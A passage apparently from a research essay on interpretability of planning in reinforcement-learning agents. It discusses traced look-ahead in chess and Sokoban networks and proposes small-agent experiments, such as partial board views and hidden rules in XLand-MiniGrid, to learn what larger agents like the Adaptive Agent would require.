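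Size alone may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because researchers traced look-ahead in the much larger chess network, which keeps separate activations for each square. The main difficulty is that a larger network is harder to explain completely. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label every channel even in their small network, and a transformer that can look back over 1,800 steps has far more places to hold spare copies of a goal or a rule.

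Researchers could test most of these differences separately in a small agent. They could train the Sokoban network with a view of only part of the board, with coloured targets and an instruction naming the colour to fill, or with boxes that slide only in some levels. XLand-MiniGrid, an open-source environment with XLand-style goals and rules in a two-dimensional grid, would allow similar experiments with hidden rules. If the path channels survived a limited view but disappeared when the rules varied, for example, researchers would know that an agent like the Adaptive Agent needs different methods because of its changing rules rather than its first-person view.
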